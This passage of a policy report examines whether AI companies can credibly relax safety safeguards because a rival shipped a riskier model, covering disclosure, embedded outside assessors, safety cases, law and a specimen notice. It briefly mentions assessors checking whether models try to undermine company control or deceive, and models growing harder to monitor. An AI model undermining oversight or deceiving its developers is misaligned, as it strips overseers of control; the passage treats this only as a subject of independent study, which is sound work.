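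Anthropic paused after OpenAI had paused twice. That order is consistent with visible caution spreading between companies, but also with both companies becoming alarmed by the same technical developments or giving in to the same public pressure. None of the pauses was a response to a rival releasing a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, so they can't show whether a marginal-risk clause would lower standards in that situation. They do count against the simplest prediction, that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible.

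### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared safety standards. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, the company had already asked for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents.

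According to Constantin, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before moving past each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI argues that the rules need to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. These rules would be close to the fixed floor in the earlier example, except that they would also apply to D and E. If every serious developer joined and complied, a company would have much less reason to relax its own requirements because of a rival.

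OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A single number would make it easier to tell who had reached a threshold. But companies would have to calculate it on the same text, and none of their models could have seen that text in training. Two models with the same score might also differ greatly in their ability to hack or to help with biological weapons.

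Altman and Brockman also don't say in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. Until someone settles these questions, a company that stopped at a limit would have no assurance that its rivals would stop too, and OpenAI's marginal-risk clause would still allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a rival that kept going.

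There may be little time to work out the details. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and it says Astra is already harder to monitor than the model before it.

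## What would make a company's claim credible to outsiders

A company that wants to relax a safety requirement because of a rival has a conflict of interest. It gains from the change, yet it tests the rival's model, judges the evidence, decides what to publish and can rewrite the policy it is applying. Its staff may be honest, but outsiders can't tell whether its claim is honest if every step takes place inside the company.

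Each of the usual remedies solves part of the credibility problem. A public notice stops the company from acting in secret, but the company still judges its own evidence. An outside reviewer can judge the evidence if the company shares it. Laws can require the company to publish, and rules it sets in advance can stop it from choosing a standard to suit the model it wants to sell.

### Notice before or after the change

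If a company announces lower safety requirements before they take effect, outside experts have time to object. The rival also has a chance to fix its safeguards, which would remove the reason for the change. If the company announces the change afterwards, experts can only try to persuade it to reverse something its customers may already rely on.

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect. For changes to safeguards described in a Risk Report, it promises to report the noteworthy ones, generally in the next report, which could be six months later. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. OpenAI sets no deadline for acknowledging that it has relaxed its requirements under its Preparedness Framework.

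Advance notice could tell attackers which protection will soon be weaker. A company could reduce this risk by giving the technical details only to a reviewer and the government, while telling the public which safeguard and models the change affects and why. Waiting a month would rarely do much harm. Security staff who urgently need a less restricted model could get it through a vetting programme in the meantime.

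The content of the notice matters as much as its timing. A statement that a company has "adjusted its cyber safeguards in light of developments in the wider ecosystem" would arguably satisfy OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a change, but it is too vague for anyone to disprove. If the company instead names a downloadable model and publishes that model's score on 40 specified hacking tasks, any competent laboratory can repeat the test.

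A specific statement also carries more legal risk than a vague one. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A company could break this rule by inventing a test result, but a remark about the wider ecosystem would be hard to prove false.

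### How fully companies report changes to their policies

Companies often leave things out when they describe revisions to their own frameworks. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and the change logs, marked-up copies and announcements that explained each revision. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment.

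A Claude model made the first pass through 710 entries, using written coding rules. It recorded whether each commitment had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or stayed the same, and whether the later version had added new commitments. For each substantive change, it also recorded whether someone reading only the company's explanation would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. Zhu settled the disputed cases.

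For eight of the pairs, the company had published some explanation. These revisions contained 392 changes of substance, and the explanations did not fully identify 64% of them. For 34% of the changes, the company mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it, and for another 30% it didn't mention the change at all. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no explanation.

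About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure makes the trend look worse than it was because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, slightly under half of all changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment.

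In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in its change log. Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, but described its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement.

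Longer explanations didn't help much. Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite at length, but Zhu found that the explanation didn't fully identify 58 of 86 changes. Marked-up copies, which show every edit, worked better. For the small revision that followed the rewrite, Anthropic's marked-up copy showed all five substantive changes, while its written summaries left two of them unclear. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every changed commitment and the direction of the change, which would take little effort.

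The study has serious limits. Only Zhu coded the documents by hand, and the models used to check the work were all versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies in the sample. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but matched it much more often on whether the company had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% one. Zhu has no comparable figure for other industries and does not infer that companies deliberately hid anything.

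A company can also use a marginal-risk clause without editing its framework, which the study would not detect. Still, companies that leave this much out when they choose to explain themselves would probably not write a very informative notice if they had promised only to acknowledge relaxing their safety requirements.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside reviewers could address another part of the conflict of interest, which is that the company decides how to interpret the evidence. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside researchers work inside their companies.

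Amodei promised in September that these researchers would have the same kind of access as employees and would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto over METR's conclusions.

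Sam Altman had promised employee-like access too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations with narrower assignments.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up its research | Employee-like, for six people | Its own conclusions, with some redactions |
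| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and probably its monitoring | Versions of the model and records from that run | Its own findings, with redactions and possible delays |
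| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and internal safety arguments | A report that leaves out models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Tools for analysing the models' internal workings | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

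An assessor's right to publish its conclusions is worth less if the company can remove the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had left out.

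The public can therefore learn what METR thinks but can't check most of its reasoning. This is still better than having only the company's opinion, because METR doesn't profit from Anthropic's releases. But METR's independence matters a great deal when outsiders have to trust its reasoning. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it works from a research centre that also houses employees of AI laboratories. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. This may be the most important objection for a decision to relax safety requirements, since Anthropic could end the arrangement when METR's opinion mattered most.

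Anthropic's rules for the formal reviewers of its Risk Reports address some concerns about independence. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have family or romantic relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version misrepresented the evidence.

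OpenAI's assessors have less access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

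*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a lot in a dispute over lowered safety requirements, because employees would know whether the company had acted on evidence or because customers were leaving. However, Apollo may tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

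Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is similarly open about its restrictions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company refused. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public one, so the directors will have a source of information that management doesn't control.

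Neither company's arrangement clearly covers a decision to relax a safeguard because of a rival. Anthropic's comes closer, because METR has broad access and Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify the company's commitments. But Anthropic has not publicly promised to show METR a proposed relaxation in advance or to wait for its opinion. OpenAI's assessors mostly study how its models behave and whether its staff would notice misbehaviour. A marginal-risk clause is most likely to affect safeguards against misuse by criminals, which none of the four mainly studies.

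*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. That is sensible for security flaws. But if an assessor concludes that a planned relaxation of safety requirements is unjustified, the public should hear this before the change takes effect.

METR is in an unusual position because it works with both companies. An evaluator with access to two rivals' models could run the same attacks on each and publish only which one held up better, so neither company would have to reveal its safeguards to the other. METR would presumably need both companies' permission to use what it learned.

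METR has already reviewed several AI companies together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which private information it could disclose.

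### Safety cases

A reviewer needs a definite argument to examine. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, this is often a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share them.

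The writer of a safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence and stated assumptions. In a safety case for relaxing a requirement, the main claim might be that removing a certain filter from a model will not raise the yearly chance of severe harm by more than a stated amount. The smaller claims would cover what the rival's model can do, who can use it, how much attackers gain from having both models, and how well the remaining safeguards work.

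Splitting the argument into separate claims makes disagreement easier to locate. A reviewer might accept that a rival's model is just as good at hacking but reject the claim that attackers would gain nothing from a second model. Readers could then see that the argument fails even though most of the evidence is sound. Apollo's work at OpenAI similarly examines four separate claims, including that training did not give models a reason to undermine oversight.

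A company that writes its own safety case still has a conflict of interest, and may look only for evidence that supports its conclusion. To counter this, it could pay somebody else to write the best argument against the change. It could also state in advance what would prove it wrong. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI already documents foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks "may no longer hold". If it published those conditions whenever it relaxed a safeguard, outsiders would know when to ask it to restore the safeguard.

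### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all have rules about changes to safety frameworks.

| Rules | What a company must do when its framework changes |
|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish material changes |
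| EU code of practice | Record how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |

These rules make it harder for a company to change its policy quietly, although they mostly let it explain changes after making them. They also don't require a complete list of changes. In Zhu's sample, companies failed to fully identify 60% of changes in revisions they finished before the Californian law took effect, and 67% afterwards. There were too few revisions to tell whether the law had any effect, but companies clearly still left many changes without full disclosure.

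A larger gap is that these rules may not require a company to publish anything when it uses an exception already in its framework, because using the exception does not change the framework. The rules are even less likely to apply to OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, because that clause is not in the framework OpenAI publishes to comply with the Californian law.

OpenAI's duty to report on individual models might cover a relaxation, but OpenAI itself judges whether it does. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. A company that has just decided to lower a safeguard presumably believes that its case still holds. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but sees no need for an update if a model's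 capabilities have not materially changed. Removing a filter therefore need not lead to an update, because it makes a model easier to misuse without changing its capabilities.

The EU code treats comparisons with other companies' models differently for security than for other safeguards. Its security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Read literally, even this exemption is narrow, because an equally capable model does not qualify.

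The code has no matching exemption for safeguards against misuse. A company must keep its model's risk acceptable, but it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could try to include a comparison with rivals in them. This is probably why Williams and colleagues found the code unclear on this point.

Another part of the code lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model's risks must be acceptable, and the company must know enough about its capabilities and protections to make the comparison. A rival's model with poor safeguards would fail the first condition. The code therefore seems to allow comparisons with open models for security and with well-protected models for safety, but it gives little support to a company that wants to match a careless competitor. The AI Office could settle the matter by confirming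 this reading.

### Rules that a company fixes in advance

A company can also restrict its own later choices by writing precise conditions before a rival releases anything. The conditions in OpenAI's clause are too vague to do this.

The company first needs to specify the trigger, the event that allows it to consider a change. A precise trigger would be that anyone can download the rival's model and an independent laboratory has found it at least as good as the company's own on a published list of dangerous tasks.

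The company should also state the largest increase in risk it would tolerate. In the earlier example, a relaxation raised the yearly chance of a severe attack by as much as 0.784 percentage points. With a limit of 0.1 points, the company could go ahead only if at least 87% of the extra attacks would have happened anyway through the rival's model. A reviewer would then know what the company has to prove, though the limit wouldn't make estimates of that share more reliable. The limit should apply to all of a year's relaxations combined, because otherwise the company could split one large change into ten small ones that each stay under it.

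A fixed minimum safety standard guards against errors in these estimates. It works best if the company states it as a result that others can measure, such as the share of persistent attackers its safeguards stop. A promise to keep "strong monitoring" would be easy to reinterpret.

A company that relaxes a safeguard should set an expiry date. Without one, the safeguard could stay weaker simply because nobody reviewed the decision. If the relaxation ended after 90 days, the company would have to repeat its tests and publish a new case to continue it. Each relaxation should also apply only to named models, so that a more capable successor starts with full protection.

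The company should sometimes restore the safeguard sooner. If the rival's model is closed, the obvious condition is that the rival withdraws it or protects it better. An open-weight model will remain available, so the company needs other conditions, such as defenders repairing most of the flaws the model can exploit, or investigators tracing attacks to the company's own model.

A company could still rewrite these rules when they became inconvenient. It could make this harder by promising that any weakening amendment will take effect only after six months and will never apply to a rival's model that is already available. The company might occasionally have to keep a useless safeguard for half a year, but the rules would have some force when it has a strong commercial reason to change them, which is the situation they are meant for.

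### How American water law limits weaker permits

American law already has a system of this kind for water pollution. A factory needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river, and the permit limits how much it may discharge. Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act generally prevents regulators from weakening these limits when they renew or change a permit, but it allows some exceptions. The table lists the main ones, except for a few special variances, with a rough AI equivalent for each.

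| When a permit may become weaker | Rough equivalent for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|
| The factory has changed substantially | The company has removed the dangerous ability from its model |
| New information would have justified a weaker limit when the regulator issued the permit | Better tests show that the model was never dangerous in that way |
| The regulator made a technical or legal mistake | The company finds an error in its original assessment |
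| Events outside the factory's control make a weaker limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy | A supplier's failure disables a safeguard and the company can't replace it |
| The factory installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still couldn't meet the limit | The company built the safeguard it promised, but attackers get past it more often than expected |

The exceptions do not include another factory polluting more. There is one for events outside the factory's control, which might include a competitor's behaviour, but it applies only if the weaker limit is necessary. A rival's release may make an AI company's filter less useful, but the company can still keep it on.

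Even a factory that qualifies for an exception can't make its new limit weaker than the current national standards for its industry, or so weak that the river violates its water quality standard. If a factory upstream pollutes the river more, a factory downstream has less room to weaken its own limit, because the river is already closer to violating the standard. A marginal-risk clause would have the opposite effect, giving an AI company more room to lower its safety requirements when a rival releases a riskier model.

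This comparison is imperfect because pollution from two factories adds up, while two AI models may partly replace each other. The water rules are therefore a better guide for accidents, theft from a second company and loss of control than for misuse where one model can almost fully replace the other.

The water permit rules also depend on a regulator and on measurements that AI policy lacks. The regulator decides whether to weaken a permit, normally after publishing a draft and giving the public at least 30 days to comment, and inspectors can measure the pollutants in a river. An AI company could already copy the list of grounds and the first kind of floor, but nobody can measure the total risk from everyone's models in the same way.

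### A specimen notice

A company that wanted to cite rivals' models as one of its grounds for lowering its safety requirements could publish a notice like the one below. The companies, models and figures are invented. The notice concerns hacking because the independent evidence about open-weight models is best in that area.

| Part of the notice | Contents |
|---|---|
| Dates | Published March 1, 2027. Takes effect March 31, 2027. |
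| Change | Larch 3 will no longer refuse to turn published flaws in ordinary business software into working attacks. Monitoring and account bans continue. The newer Larch 4 keeps all its safeguards. |
| Claim | Heron, a rival's model that anyone has been able to download since January, already gives attackers the same help. The company would not make this change if Heron did not exist. |
| Evidence about the rival | Without refusals, Heron completed 31 of 40 test attacks and Larch 3 completed 29. Investigators found that criminals had used Heron in two break-ins in February. Other laboratories can obtain the tasks and repeat the tests. |
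| Evidence about overall risk | In a trial on harmless substitute tasks, 22 of 60 people succeeded with Heron alone. With Heron and the less protected Larch 3, 23 of 60 succeeded. |
| Tolerance | All relaxations in any 12 months may together add no more than 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of severe harm. The company's best estimate for this one is 0.01 points, and its high estimate is 0.04. It has made no others this year. |
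| Floor | The remaining safeguards must stop at least 80% of serious attempts at misuse. In the latest outside tests, they stopped 86%. |
| Reviewer | The Alder Institute, which a charitable foundation pays, saw all the evidence. It agrees with the findings about Heron but considers the trial too small to support the best estimate. It accepts the high estimate. Its full opinion accompanies this notice. |
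| Expiry | The refusals return on June 29, 2027, unless the company repeats the tests and publishes a new notice 30 days earlier. |
| Restoration | The refusals return within seven days if investigators trace a serious attack to Larch 3, if the remaining safeguards fall below the floor, or if updates have fixed most of the flaws that Heron can exploit. |

The reviewer's objection is probably the most useful part. With only 60 people in each group, the trial is too small to show that the company's model adds nothing, though a company could easily present it that way. The two groups differed by one success, but that result is compatible with a real advantage of up to about 19 percentage points for those who had both models. The company therefore has to rely on its high estimate, which leaves it only 0.01 points for any other relaxation that year.
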